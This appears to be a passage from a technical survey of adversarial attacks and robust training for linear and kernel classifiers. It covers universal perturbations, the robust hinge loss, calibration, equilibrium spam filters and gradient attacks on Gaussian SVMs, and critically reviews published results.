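A universal perturbation is a single change that the attacker adds to every input. Finding a good universal perturbation against one two-class linear classifier is much easier than finding one perturbation that fools many classifiers, because adding v changes every input's score by the same amount, w·v, where w is the classifier's weight vector.

If w·v is negative, every score falls, so inputs that the classifier labels +1 may change to −1, but none can change the other way. If w·v is positive, only inputs labelled −1 can change. Su and colleagues conclude that a universal perturbation can change the classifier's answer on at most as many inputs as the larger predicted class contains. With a large enough budget, moving every input directly towards the other class reaches this limit.

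They confirmed this on linear SVMs. On 2,115 test images of the digits 0 and 1, the share of changed answers levelled off at 53.66%, or 1,135 images. On photographs of dogs and trucks, it levelled off at 52.93%. For the digits, the perturbation had to be of length 3 to reach that level, compared with an average of 1.74 when each image had its own smallest perturbation, because a universal perturbation must be long enough for the image furthest from the boundary.

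With a summed loss, an attacker here faces many copies of the opposed pair, since every change that lowers the margins of one class raises those of the other. If the classifier labels all 1,135 ones and 980 zeros in the digits correctly, lowering the margins of the ones reduces the summed reverse hinge loss only while more than 980 ones are still classified correctly. The search therefore stops after changing the labels of 155 images, or 7.3%, no matter how large the budget is.

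The negative margin works best here, although it did worst in the comparison of attacks on pairs of classifiers. Because there are more ones than zeros, the summed negative margin keeps increasing as the attacker shifts the scores against the ones, and a large enough budget changes the answer on all 1,135 of them. The summed logistic loss is convex, so its maximum is at one end of the range of possible score changes. With a large budget, the loss is higher at the end where the ones are misclassified, but gradient ascent may reach the other end, where the 980 zeros are misclassified instead.

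With a small budget, the smaller class can be the better target, because it may have more inputs close to the boundary. Su and colleagues overlook this in a corollary about normally distributed data, where they always target the larger class. An attacker who knows the weights can choose the better target without a loss function, by counting the inputs of each class whose distance to the boundary is within the budget and targeting the class with more.

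A universal perturbation can change a larger share of answers when there are more classes. It adds a fixed amount to each class's score, so inputs already assigned to the class that gains most stay there. Every other class can lose all its inputs if the perturbation is large enough. The highest possible share of changed answers is therefore one minus the share of the smallest class, which is 90% for ten equal classes. Su and colleagues changed 90.48% of answers on all ten digits with a perturbation of length 1, and 89.60% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with a length of 0.5.

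Their perturbation points along the weights of the smallest class. Another class with larger weights in a similar direction can gain more from it, contrary to their claim that the smallest class must gain most. For example, if the smallest class has weights (1, 1) and another has (3, 0), each step along (1, 1) adds 2 to the smallest class's score and 3 to the other's.

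## The hinge loss in training and in attack

Every attack described so far targets a classifier that has already been trained. In adversarial training, where the defender trains on attacked inputs, the loss guides the choice of weights as well as the attack.

### The robust hinge loss

Because the hinge loss never increases with the margin, it is highest at the lowest margin the attacker can reach, m − ε‖w‖*. Its value there is the robust hinge loss:

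max(0, 1 − m + ε‖w‖*).

The training procedure in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* computes this worst case from the formula before each weight update.

With the robust hinge loss, an input needs a margin of at least 1 + ε‖w‖*, instead of 1, to have zero loss. An input that the attacker can push to the boundary has a robust hinge loss of at least 1. The average robust hinge loss is therefore an upper bound on the error rate under attack, just as the average ordinary hinge loss bounds the ordinary error rate from above.

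The table shows four inputs, for weights of Euclidean length 1 and ε = 1.

| Margin | Hinge | Robust hinge | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| −1 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| Total | 2.5 | 5 | 2 inputs |

The loss also depends on the scale of the weights. In the running example the input lies 4 units from the boundary, so m = 4‖w‖ and the robust hinge loss is max(0, 1 − (4 − ε)‖w‖). With a budget of ε = 3, the loss is max(0, 1 − ‖w‖), which falls as the weights grow and reaches zero at ‖w‖ = 1. With ε = 5, it is 1 + ‖w‖, which falls as the weights shrink. Training therefore pushes ‖w‖ up for correctly classified inputs farther than ε from the boundary and down for those closer than ε.

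For a fixed input, the margin is linear in w and b, and the norm is convex, so the robust hinge and logistic losses are both convex in the weights. Ribeiro and colleagues use this convexity to train linear models much faster than methods designed for deep learning. For classification, they rewrite the problem with extra variables and run projected gradient descent on the weights.

### Regularisation as robustness

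An ordinary SVM minimises the total hinge loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which is called regularisation. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that this penalty is equivalent to an attack on the training data. In their theorem all the training inputs share one budget, so the sizes of the perturbations may add up to at most c. The highest total hinge loss the attacker can cause is then

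Σ max(0, 1 − mᵢ) + c‖w‖*.

In the proof, a perturbation of size d lowers a margin by at most d‖w‖* and raises the hinge loss by no more than that, so the whole budget c adds at most c‖w‖* to the loss. The attacker reaches this limit by using the whole budget on one input with a margin of 1 or less, where the hinge loss rises by as much as the margin falls. The theorem assumes that no linear classifier separates the two classes, which guarantees that such an input exists.

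In the table above, a shared budget of 1 raises the total from 2.5 to 3.5, while a separate budget of 1 for each input raises it to 5. A shared budget of 4 raises it to 6.5, more than the separate budgets do, because the attacker no longer wastes part of the budget on the input with a margin of 3.

SVMs usually penalise the squared norm. Xu and colleagues note that this gives the same classifiers once c is adjusted.

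The equivalence can fail if the classes are separable. One example has two training inputs with a single feature, 1 with label +1 and −1 with label −1, and a shared budget of 0.5. The regularised loss is lowest at w = 1 and b = 0, where it is 0.5. The loss under attack is also 0.5 there, but it falls to zero at w = 2. With a Gaussian kernel, the training data are always separable in the kernel's feature space, so the penalty is only an upper bound on the damage. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes this bound as often over-conservative and adversarial training of kernel classifiers as an open problem. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends Ribeiro and colleagues' approach to kernels by perturbing the features instead of the inputs.

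The theorem is easy to misread as giving each input its own budget, as *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (Bao, Scott and Sugiyama, 2020) does when citing it. Training against an attack with a separate budget for each input leads to the robust hinge loss, where an input stops contributing once its margin is large enough, whereas the SVM's penalty applies however large the margins are.

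Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets overly conservative. This is reasonable for random noise, which rarely pushes every input in the worst direction at once, but a spammer who edits each message separately can do so. An ordinary SVM with c = nε, where n is the number of training inputs, still minimises an upper bound on the total robust hinge loss, but the bound can be loose. In the example, the bound is 6.5 and the loss is 5.

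### Separate losses for attacker and defender

A defender needs a loss that is an upper bound on the error, while an attacker needs a function whose optimum is a misclassified example whenever the perturbation budget allows misclassification.

The hinge loss meets both requirements against a two-class linear classifier, provided the attacker maximises it exactly. But gradient ascent never moves the input with a margin of 1.5 in the table, so the defender trains on a loss of 0 instead of the worst-case loss of 0.5. To fix this, the defender can run the attack on the negative margin and then compute the hinge loss at the altered input, which equals the robust hinge loss exactly.

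With more than two classes, even maximising the loss exactly can fail to find an adversarial example. Robey and colleagues show this for cross-entropy with a three-class example and a budget of 0.8. They therefore propose training in which the attacker maximises the margin loss and the defender minimises cross-entropy. They call this a non-zero-sum game because the attacker and defender no longer optimise the same function.

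BETA, short for "best targeted attack", runs one search per rival class, like Gowal and colleagues' MultiTargeted. Each training step runs BETA on an image, then updates the weights to lower the cross-entropy on the altered image.

Robey and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 neural network on the CIFAR-10 photographs with a max-norm budget of 8/255. They were mainly interested in robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls. The table gives robust accuracy at the best checkpoint, chosen on separate validation images, and at the last one. APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size.

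| Attack used in training | Tested with 10-step PGD: best, last | Tested with APGD: best, last |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 46.74%, 39.90% | 44.36%, 42.62% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.67%, 45.39% | 44.32%, 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.96%, 48.67% | 45.27%, 45.25% |

Training with BETA nearly eliminated the fall, but with 10 steps it didn't improve the best checkpoint. The size of the fall also depends on the attack used for testing. The PGD-trained network lost 6.8 points against PGD but only 1.7 against APGD. Its last checkpoint did better against APGD than against PGD, though APGD is supposed to be the stronger attack, so at least one of these attacks probably missed many adversarial examples.

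It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the loss. BETA runs nine searches per image where PGD runs one, so it uses about nine times as many gradient computations for the same number of steps per search. A comparison with single-search PGD on the margin loss would have separated the effect of the loss from that of the extra searches.

In tests on nine published robust networks, 30 steps of BETA gave robust accuracies within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack's and took about a fifth of the time. However, a targeted version of APGD with the same number of steps matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine.

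### Calibration

Robey and colleagues keep the usual kind of loss for the defender. Bao and colleagues ask whether minimizing such a loss in training also minimizes the error under attack.

They study the question one input at a time. Suppose an input has the label +1 with probability η and −1 otherwise, and let φ be the loss as a function of the margin. A classifier that gives the input a score s has an expected loss of

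ηφ(s) + (1 − η)φ(−s).

The expected error under attack has the same form, with the error in place of φ. The loss is calibrated if, for every input and every η, bringing a classifier close enough to the lowest possible expected loss also brings it as close as desired to the lowest possible expected error under attack.

Bao and colleagues consider linear classifiers with b = 0 and a weight vector of length 1. An attacker with a Euclidean budget ε then succeeds exactly when the margin is at most ε. Bao and colleagues prove that no convex loss, including the hinge, logistic and squared losses, is calibrated for the classification error under this attack.

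The proof considers inputs for which both labels are equally likely (η = ½). If the score is within ε of zero, the attacker succeeds whichever label is correct, so the expected error is 1. If the score is further from zero, the expected error is ½. A calibrated loss must therefore have a lower expected value outside this range than inside it. But if φ is convex, the expected loss is convex and symmetric around zero, so it has a minimum at zero.

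The table shows the expected values for η = ½ and ε = 0.5. The last column is for a ramp loss, min(1, max(0, (1 − m + β)/2)), with shift β = 0.6. It resembles a hinge loss capped at 1, and the cap makes it non-convex.

| Score | Error under attack | Hinge | Logistic | Shifted ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The hinge loss is the same at all three scores, and the logistic loss is lowest at zero, where the attacker always succeeds. Only the ramp loss is lowest at the best score. The theorem also applies to the robust hinge loss. With weights of length 1, this loss is max(0, 1 − m + ε), which is the hinge loss shifted right by ε and so is still convex.

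This failure is limited because it requires inputs with almost evenly split labels. If η stays at least some fixed distance from ½ for every input, both the hinge loss and the robust hinge loss are calibrated. For the logistic loss, that distance must be large enough that the score minimizing its expected value, log(η/(1 − η)), is more than ε from zero. When ε = 0.1, η must be above about 0.525 or below about 0.475, and few images of handwritten digits are ambiguous enough to fall between those values.

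Bao and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell the digit 0 from each of the other nine, and measured the error under attack with ε = 0.1. The average error over the nine tasks was 10.3% for the ramp loss, 11.4% for the hinge loss, 13.0% for a sigmoid loss and 28.6% for the logistic loss. The sigmoid loss is a smooth, non-convex alternative to the ramp. Bao and colleagues conclude that non-convex losses, especially the ramp, outperform convex ones.

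Calibration doesn't explain this ranking. The sigmoid loss is calibrated but did worse than the hinge loss on seven of the nine tasks. The ramp loss did best, but it isn't calibrated at the reported shift of 0.5. The corrected version of the paper requires a shift between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which here means between 0.9 and 1.1. The original version allowed any shift between 0 and 2.

The correction also withdraws a claim that calibration always guarantees a good result over a whole dataset. The guarantee may fail because the same linear classifier has to score all the inputs and may be unable to give each its best score.

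### Attackers with a loss of their own

In adversarial training, the attacker usually tries to maximize the defender's loss. Real spammers want their mail delivered, which is a slightly different goal. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gives the two sides separate losses. The defender chooses the weights of a spam filter, and the sender alters the emails. Each side minimizes its own loss plus a penalty, which depends on the size of the weights for the defender and on the squared size of the changes for the sender.

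The sender in this model represents everyone who sends email, honest or not, and incurs a loss whenever an email gets a high spam score. This loss conflicts with the defender's for spam but is identical to it for legitimate mail, which both sides want delivered. If the filter's weights are fixed and the sender uses a logistic loss, the best change to a spam message solves the weighted problem described earlier, with the logistic penalty.

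But the weights aren't fixed, because the learner and the attacker move at the same time, without seeing each other's choice. Brückner and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own. If there are several equilibria, the two sides may prepare for different ones and both do badly, so Brückner and colleagues want conditions under which there is only one.

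Their theorem requires convex, smooth losses with the same second derivative with respect to the score. Two losses meet this last condition exactly when they differ by a straight line. The logistic losses for the two labels do, because

log(1 + exp(s)) − log(1 + exp(−s)) = s.

The theorem does not cover a sender who maximises the defender's logistic loss, because minimising the negative of that loss is not a convex problem.

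The hinge loss can't be paired with its mirror image in this way, even if smoothness is set aside, because it bends at a margin of 1 and its mirror image bends at −1, so their curvatures don't match. Brückner and colleagues are therefore wrong to suggest that any loss of the margin can be paired this way and to name the hinge loss as an example. A hinge at 0 does work, with max(0, −m) for the defender and the reverse hinge loss, max(0, m), for a spammer, since both bend at the same point. Their second game uses smoothed versions of these two functions, which they call trigonometric losses.

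The theorem also requires strong enough penalties. If all emails count equally, the product of the two penalty weights must be at least 1 in the logistic game and above 1 in the trigonometric game. The more freely the sender can change emails, the more the defender has to restrain the filter's weights. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In tests of the logistic game, repeated runs still reached the same equilibrium when the product was a quarter of the required minimum. When it was even smaller, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

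The first email experiment trained filters on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages and altered the emails as the equilibrium predicts. The table gives results for mail from an email provider. The F-measure combines the share of spam that the filter catches with the share of flagged messages that are spam, and a perfect score is 1.

| Filter | F-measure, unaltered emails | F-measure, equilibrium attack |
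|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.957 | 0.912 |
| Equilibrium filter, logistic losses | 0.924 | 0.925 |
| SVM | 0.955 | 0.928 |
| Equilibrium filter, trigonometric losses | 0.939 | 0.939 |

The equilibrium filters did better under attack and worse without one. This test favours them, because the attacker behaves exactly as their training assumed.

A second experiment used real emails that arrived after the training period. Brückner and colleagues divided each of four collections into 20 consecutive periods, which gave 80 comparisons between any two filters. The trigonometric equilibrium filter was significantly better than the ordinary SVM in 65 of them and worse in 2. The logistic equilibrium filter beat logistic regression by 59 to 5, and the trigonometric filter beat the logistic equilibrium filter by 30 to 22.

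These gains came from modelling the sender, not from the training loss alone. An SVM trained with the trigonometric loss but without a model of the sender never outperformed the ordinary SVM and did worse 53 times.

It is harder to tell whether the sender's separate loss helped. The trigonometric equilibrium filter also beat a filter trained against a worst-case spammer, by 57 to 3, but that spammer could only delete words, up to 25 per message, while the equilibrium sender could also add them. On the provider's mail, the sender in the trigonometric game added about 18 words per spam message and deleted 24. It made less than one change of either kind per legitimate message, as expected from a loss that is nearly flat for emails the filter already accepts.

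The equilibrium filters had little advantage on a collection that spanned only a few months, where the later emails probably resembled the training emails. Their lead on the provider's mail also shrank as training emails were added. Training them took up to 150 times as long as training an ordinary filter.

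## Experiments on kernel classifiers

With a Gaussian kernel, a classifier's score is a weighted sum of Gaussians centered on training points. An attacker who follows the score's gradient can move away from the boundary even when an adversarial example is close by. Changing the attack loss rarely helps with two classes, but it can help a great deal with ten. In one experiment on handwritten digits, it raised the attack's success rate from 24% to 100%.

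### The gradient of a sum of bumps

A two-class classifier with a Gaussian (RBF) kernel gives the input x the score

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) + b,

where the xᵢ are training points, the yᵢ are their labels, and training chooses the weights αᵢ, which are never negative. The training points with non-zero weights are the support vectors. The gradient is

∇f(x) = 2γ Σ αᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x) exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²).

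Each term is a vector from x to a training point, reversed if the point's label is −1. Lowering the score therefore moves x away from the +1 points and towards the −1 points. The exponential gives the nearest points the most weight.

At a distance of 10 from a training point with α = 1, the point's contribution to the gradient has length 0.007 if γ = 0.05 and about 2 × 10⁻²¹ if γ = 0.5. Sign steps and normalised steps can work with a gradient this small, but they can't correct one that points the wrong way.

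In an example with one feature, a +1 training point at 1 and a −1 training point at 2, with equal weights and b = 0, the boundary is at 1.5 for every γ. An attacker who starts at 0 has to move right, past the +1 point, to cross it. In gradient descent on the score, the +1 point's term moves the input left and the −1 point's term moves it right. At the starting point, the two terms cancel when γ = (log 2)/3, or about 0.23. If γ is smaller, gradient descent moves right and crosses the boundary, but if γ is larger, it moves left and the score shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, derive the general formula for this threshold.

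Using another strictly decreasing attack loss would not help, because its gradient would point in the same direction. Changing the starting point can help. If the attacker may move the input by up to 1.6 and starts at a random point within that range, gradient descent with small steps succeeds 74% of the time when γ = 0.1 and 27% when γ = 1.

The constant b matters too, because the score approaches b far from all training points. In this example, moving left would eventually work if b were slightly negative, but not if it were positive. The successful input would resemble neither class. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), by Biggio and colleagues, reported that plain gradient descent on the score is enough to evade kernel SVMs. The same group's malware attack adds a term that keeps the input near known examples of the other class.

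### Attack success and kernel width

Han and Rubinstein measured how often gradient descent on the score fools SVMs with Gaussian kernels of different widths. A larger γ means a narrower kernel. They counted an attack as successful if the classifier changed its answer within 30 steps. The table gives success rates for pairs of MNIST digits, where "1 → 2" means the attacker starts from a 1 and wants the classifier to answer 2.

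| γ | 1 → 2 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 4 | 4 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 94.1% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 17.0% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 36.3% | 15.2% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 1.5% | 12.9% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

All of these SVMs had test accuracies between 98.6% and 99.8%, so the narrow kernels lost little accuracy. The attack always succeeded against linear SVMs on the same digits. The pattern was similar on USPS, a set of digits scanned from envelopes. On Spambase, a collection of emails, the attack disguised 41.8% of spam as legitimate mail at γ = 0.2 and 13.3% at γ = 100.

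The drop can be abrupt. For 1 → 2, the success rate fell from 90.1% to 36.3% as γ rose from 0.1 to 0.125. Han and Rubinstein call this a phase transition. They explain that if the support vectors of the two classes are far apart relative to the kernel's width, an input that leaves one class gets stuck before it reaches the other.

They also propose predicting vulnerability without running an attack, using the share of one class's support vectors that have a support vector of the other class within a distance of 2/√γ, where the similarity has fallen to about 2%. For 1 → 2 at γ = 0.125, the share was 35.0%, close to the attack success rate. The prediction was much worse on USPS, where the share for 1 → 0 at γ = 0.06 was 98.3% but only 8.0% of attacks succeeded.

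Most of these failures probably happened because the attack moved in the wrong direction, as in the one-feature example, and not because the gradients were small. Han and Rubinstein rescale every step so that the most affected pixel changes by at least five intensity levels, and by more in later steps. Over 30 steps, that adds up to more than twice the full range of a pixel, so the attack could move far even when the gradients were small.

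This affects their advice that defenders choose a narrower kernel for robustness. In the one-feature example, the boundary is 1.5 units from the input at every γ, and a narrow kernel only stops gradient descent from finding it. In these experiments too, a low success rate for one attack can mean that the attack failed to find the boundary, not that the classifier is robust. The results of their second attack suggest that this happens often.

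### Lowering the top score or the ratio of the top two

Han and Rubinstein's multiclass SVMs compute a score for each class and choose the class with the highest. Their basic attack lowers the top score, f₁, without accounting for the others, so it can fail if the second-highest score, f₂, also falls and stays below f₁. Their alternative, the gradient-quotient attack, lowers the ratio f₁/f₂.

| Classifier | Lowering f₁ | Lowering f₁/f₂ |
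|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Gaussian SVM, γ = 0.5 | 24% | 100% |
| USPS, Gaussian SVM, γ = 0.5 | 38.2% | 71.2% |
| MNIST, RBF network | 79.9% | 74.1% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 100% | 100% |

On MNIST, the ratio attack also succeeded every time with other kernel widths, from γ = 0.01 to γ = 10. Narrow kernels therefore gave these ten-class SVMs no protection. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the successful attacks at γ = 0.5 changed them by an average total of about 18 per image, which is no more than an attack on a linear SVM needs.

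Both attacks always worked against the linear SVM, but the ratio attack needed a smaller change. For the first trained model, the change averaged 19.3 with the ratio attack and 28.5 with the top-score attack. The top-score attack probably needs a larger change because it moves along −w₁, where w₁ is the top class's weight vector, regardless of where the nearest rival class is.

The quotient rule shows what the ratio attack does. With r = f₁/f₂,

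∇(f₁/f₂) = (1/f₂)(∇f₁ − r∇f₂).

If both scores are positive, r is above 1 until the classifier makes an error. A descent step then lowers f₁ and raises f₂, as it would with the difference f₁ − f₂, but puts r times as much weight on f₂. At the decision boundary, r is 1 and both losses have the same descent direction.

If f₂ is negative, 1/f₂ is also negative, which reverses the step's effect on f₁. The table gives an example of each case.

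| f₁ | f₂ | Ratio | Effect on f₁ | Effect on f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | lowers it | raises it, with weight 2 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | raises it | raises it, with weight 2 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.5 | raises it | lowers it, with weight 0.5 |

The effects are shown separately for each term in the gradient, but a step can only follow their sum. In the last row, both terms hinder the attack. In the middle row, the step strengthens both the true class and its rival, so the attack may still succeed if f₂ rises past zero.

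Han and Rubinstein found that f₂ was always negative for the USPS classifier and the RBF network, the two cases where the ratio attack fell short of 100%. They saw the same problem when they tried to turn digits into a chosen digit. The attack rarely produced a 0, because the score for 0 was always negative. More than half of the digits it did turn into a 0 were 6s, so they turned each digit into a 6 first and then into a 0, which doubled the success rate.

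### The plain difference

The obvious alternative is to lower f₁ − f₂, which is the margin loss with its sign reversed. Han and Rubinstein dismiss it in a short remark, without testing it. They argue that f₁, f₂ and their difference can all shrink while f₁ stays larger than f₂, so the plain difference has the same flaw as the top score.

The one-feature example partly supports them. Let f₁ be the similarity to the training point at 1 and f₂ the similarity to the point at 2, and start at 0 again. The table shows which way each attack moves, and only attacks that move right succeed.

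| Attack lowers | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | left | left |
| f₁ − f₂ | right | left |
| f₁/f₂ | right | right |

The ratio works at every γ because the logarithm of f₁/f₂ is γ(3 − 2x), which is linear in x. Dividing one bump by the other cancels the part that makes the gradient vanish. In higher dimensions, the same calculation gives a constant gradient direction, from one training point to the other. This may be why kernel width made no difference to the ratio attack on MNIST. The cancellation is not exact there, however, because real SVM scores also contain a constant and bumps with negative weights.

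Adding a constant to both scores can be enough to remove this advantage. Adding 0.1 changes no label, but at γ = 1 it makes the ratio attack move left and fail. Adding a very large constant makes r almost 1, so the ratio attack behaves like the plain difference. An attacker could add a constant to make the ratio usable when scores are negative, but a larger constant leaves less of the ratio's advantage.

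The plain difference can also be the better choice. Suppose γ = 5, each score is twice the similarity minus 1, and the input is at 1.2. The score is 0.64 for the true class and −0.92 for the other class. Descent on the ratio moves left, towards the true class's training point, and gets stuck there. Descent on the difference moves right and crosses the boundary at 1.5.

Neither attack is always better, so how they compare on real classifiers has to be tested. No published study appears to have compared them directly, but two studies have used the plain difference on SVMs with Gaussian kernels.

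Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017), in *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, attacked the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot. A neural network turns each camera image into 4,096 features, and an SVM uses them to recognise the object. The attack lowered the difference between the true class's score and the highest other score, while keeping the Euclidean norm of the pixel changes within a limit. As the limit increased, accuracy fell about as fast for an SVM with a Gaussian kernel as for a linear one.

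The plain difference therefore doesn't always fail on Gaussian kernels. But Melis and colleagues only considered values of γ up to 0.01, and their kernels compared network features instead of pixels, so the experiment provides little evidence about the narrow kernels on which Han and Rubinstein expected the plain difference to fail. The network also made the attack easier. A random change of length 10 to the pixels moved the features by 0.022 on average, while an adversarial change of the same length moved them by 2.386, over 100 times as far.

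Sotgiu, Demontis and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Neural Rejection against Adversarial Examples*, used the same difference against a more elaborate defence. They trained Gaussian SVMs on three layers of a neural network, combined their outputs with another Gaussian SVM, and rejected any input whose highest score was below a threshold. This defence rejects inputs far from the training data, where an ordinary attack may end up. Their attack left the reject option out of the difference, so it aimed for a real class.

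To escape local minima, Sotgiu and colleagues tried a range of step sizes at every update, doubling the initial size ten times, and kept the best result. They also recommend checking that accuracy falls to zero as the budget grows. An attacker with a large enough budget could replace the image with one from another class, so if accuracy levels off above zero, the attack has probably missed adversarial examples that exist.

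### Solving for the smallest change

Su and Li (2022), in *An Efficient Method for Sample Adversarial Perturbations against Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, avoid choosing an attack loss altogether. They extend the smallest-change formula for linear SVMs to two-class kernel SVMs. For an input with a positive score, the problem is to minimise ‖v‖² subject to f(x + v) ≤ −ε, where ε is a small safety margin in the score, not a budget. At the solution, the following must hold for some μ > 0:

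- 2v + μ∇f(x + v) = 0
- f(x + v) = −ε

The first condition means that the change points in the direction that lowers the score fastest at the changed input, rather than the original one. For a linear classifier this direction is the same at both inputs, and the conditions reduce to the known formula. For a kernel classifier no formula is available, so Su and Li solve the equations numerically with a standard MATLAB routine. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which gives 785 equations in 785 unknowns.

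The attack's success depended on the safety margin ε. On 366 MNIST images of zeros and ones, the attack always fooled the classifier when ε was above 10⁻⁶ for a Gaussian kernel, 10⁻⁷ for a polynomial kernel and 10⁻⁵ for a linear one. On 4,038 photographs of dogs and trucks, a Gaussian kernel with γ = 0.001 needed an ε above 10⁻⁵. A numerical solver satisfies the equations only approximately, so with a smaller ε some inputs presumably stopped just short of the boundary. Su and Li used ε = 10⁻⁵ in the rest of their experiments.

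They also tried six values of γ between 0.00001 and 0.09 on one image of a 1 and one of an 8, and found a successful change each time. As γ increased, the change looked more like the original digit. This fits the gradient formula. A larger γ narrows the kernel, so the gradient depends mostly on the training points nearest to the input, and most of these show the same digit.

Su and Li claim that their changes are smaller than those of other methods, but their equations don't guarantee this. With a curved boundary, several changes can satisfy both conditions, so the one found may not be the smallest. Su and Li also don't compare the size of their changes with those of another attack on a nonlinear SVM. A success rate of 100% is less impressive without a limit on the size of the change, since an attacker who can change an image freely can always turn it into a training image of the other class.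 Su and Li use this argument to prove that a solution exists.

### Are kernel classifiers more robust than neural networks?

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* is the largest comparison so far. It covers Gaussian kernels, in which similarity falls exponentially with squared distance, and Laplacian kernels, in which it falls exponentially with distance. The researchers trained kernel classifiers with three losses: cross-entropy (kernel logistic regression), the hinge loss (SVMs) and the squared loss (kernel ridge regression). They compared these with fully connected and convolutional neural networks, some of them adversarially trained. Most experiments used small greyscale images of clothing (FashionMNIST), handwritten Japanese characters (KMNIST) and digits (QMNIST).

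The researchers attacked each classifier with 100-step PGD and with APGD, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. Both attacks maximised cross-entropy, regardless of which loss was used to train the classifier.

They conclude that kernel classifiers are more robust than neural networks. The table gives robust accuracy on KMNIST with a max-norm budget of 40/255.

| Classifier | Robust accuracy |
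|---|---|
| Gaussian kernel logistic regression | 73.4% |
| Convolutional network (LeNet), adversarially trained | 28.0% |
| Fully connected network, adversarially trained | 20.1% |
| Gaussian kernel SVM | 16.2% |
| Gaussian kernel ridge regression | 12.5% |
| Laplacian kernel logistic regression | 12.5% |
| LeNet, ordinary training | 4.1% |

The two adversarially trained networks were at a disadvantage because their training used a budget of only 16/255. The SVM's reported result of 16.2% also differs from the appendix, which gives 3.9% under PGD. If both figures refer to the same model, 3.9% should have been reported.

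Gaussian kernel logistic regression has the highest robust accuracy, at 73.4%. Changing the training loss or the kernel lowers this to between 12% and 17%. The model may really be that much more robust, or the attacks may work badly on it.

### The gradient-free check

To test for the second possibility, the researchers used SPSA, an attack that doesn't need the classifier's gradient. It nudges each pixel up or down at random, then nudges them all the opposite way, and compares the two losses. Averaging over several random patterns gives an estimate of the slope of the loss. If SPSA finds more adversarial examples than PGD, the gradient must be misleading, a problem known as gradient masking.

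The check found one clear case, a random feature classifier, which approximates a kernel with many random waves to run faster. With a Laplacian kernel and 50,000 features, it kept 71% accuracy on KMNIST under PGD at a budget of 40/255, but only 8% under SPSA. The researchers attribute the gap to the random frequencies, which are occasionally very high for a Laplacian kernel. High frequencies add fine ripples to the score. PGD follows the gradient of these ripples, while SPSA compares the score at two separate points, which can partly smooth them out.

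SPSA was weaker than PGD on all the other kernel classifiers tested, and the researchers take this as confirmation that the classifiers' gradients are not masked. This is weak evidence for three reasons. First, SPSA used only 16 random patterns per estimate (32 for logistic regression) on images with 784 pixels. Against the Gaussian SVM on KMNIST at 40/255, it left 58.9% accuracy where PGD left 3.9%, so it could easily miss adversarial examples that PGD also misses. Second, SPSA maximised cross-entropy and compared points so close together that it estimated nearly the same slope as PGD. In the one-feature example with γ = 1, the score is smooth, and SPSA would move left just as gradient descent does. Third, the tables of SPSA results for Gaussian kernel logistic regression cover FashionMNIST and QMNIST but not KMNIST, where the classifier scored 73.4%.

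One comparison in the appendix suggests that PGD may work less well on kernel logistic regression. Both classifiers below use a Laplacian kernel, on FashionMNIST with a budget of 55/255.

| Classifier | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under SPSA |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 0.3% | 26.6% |
| Logistic regression | 26.0% | 30.4% |

The SVM and logistic regression look about equally robust under SPSA. Under PGD, the SVM's accuracy collapses but logistic regression's does not. Logistic regression's accuracy also levels off, from 33.8% at a budget of 32/255 to 26.0% at 55/255, and Sotgiu and colleagues describe this leveling off as a warning sign. The evidence isn't conclusive, because SPSA used twice as many random patterns against logistic regression as against the SVM, and a more robust classifier could produce similar numbers.

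### Adversarial training with kernels

The same study proposes a way to train kernel classifiers against attacks. Kernel classifiers have no exact formula for the worst-case loss, so the researchers treat the score as linear around each training input. For two classes, the logistic loss and a max-norm budget ε, they minimise the sum of

log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) + ε‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₁

over the training inputs, plus the usual penalty on the size of f. For a linear classifier the gradient is w, and this is an upper bound on the worst-case logistic loss, since the loss never rises faster than the margin falls. For a curved score the bound is only approximate, and it gets worse as ε grows.

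The problem remains convex with two classes but not with more, for which the researchers use an iterative approximation. Training took about 24 hours on FashionMNIST, compared with 30 seconds for ordinary kernel logistic regression. On KMNIST, the resulting classifier had an accuracy of 88.4% on unaltered images and 82.4% under PGD with a budget of 20/255, compared with 57.6% under PGD for an ordinary LeNet. But this training deliberately flattens the score around the training inputs, so its results depend even more on whether the attacks can cross flat regions.

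### What would settle the ranking

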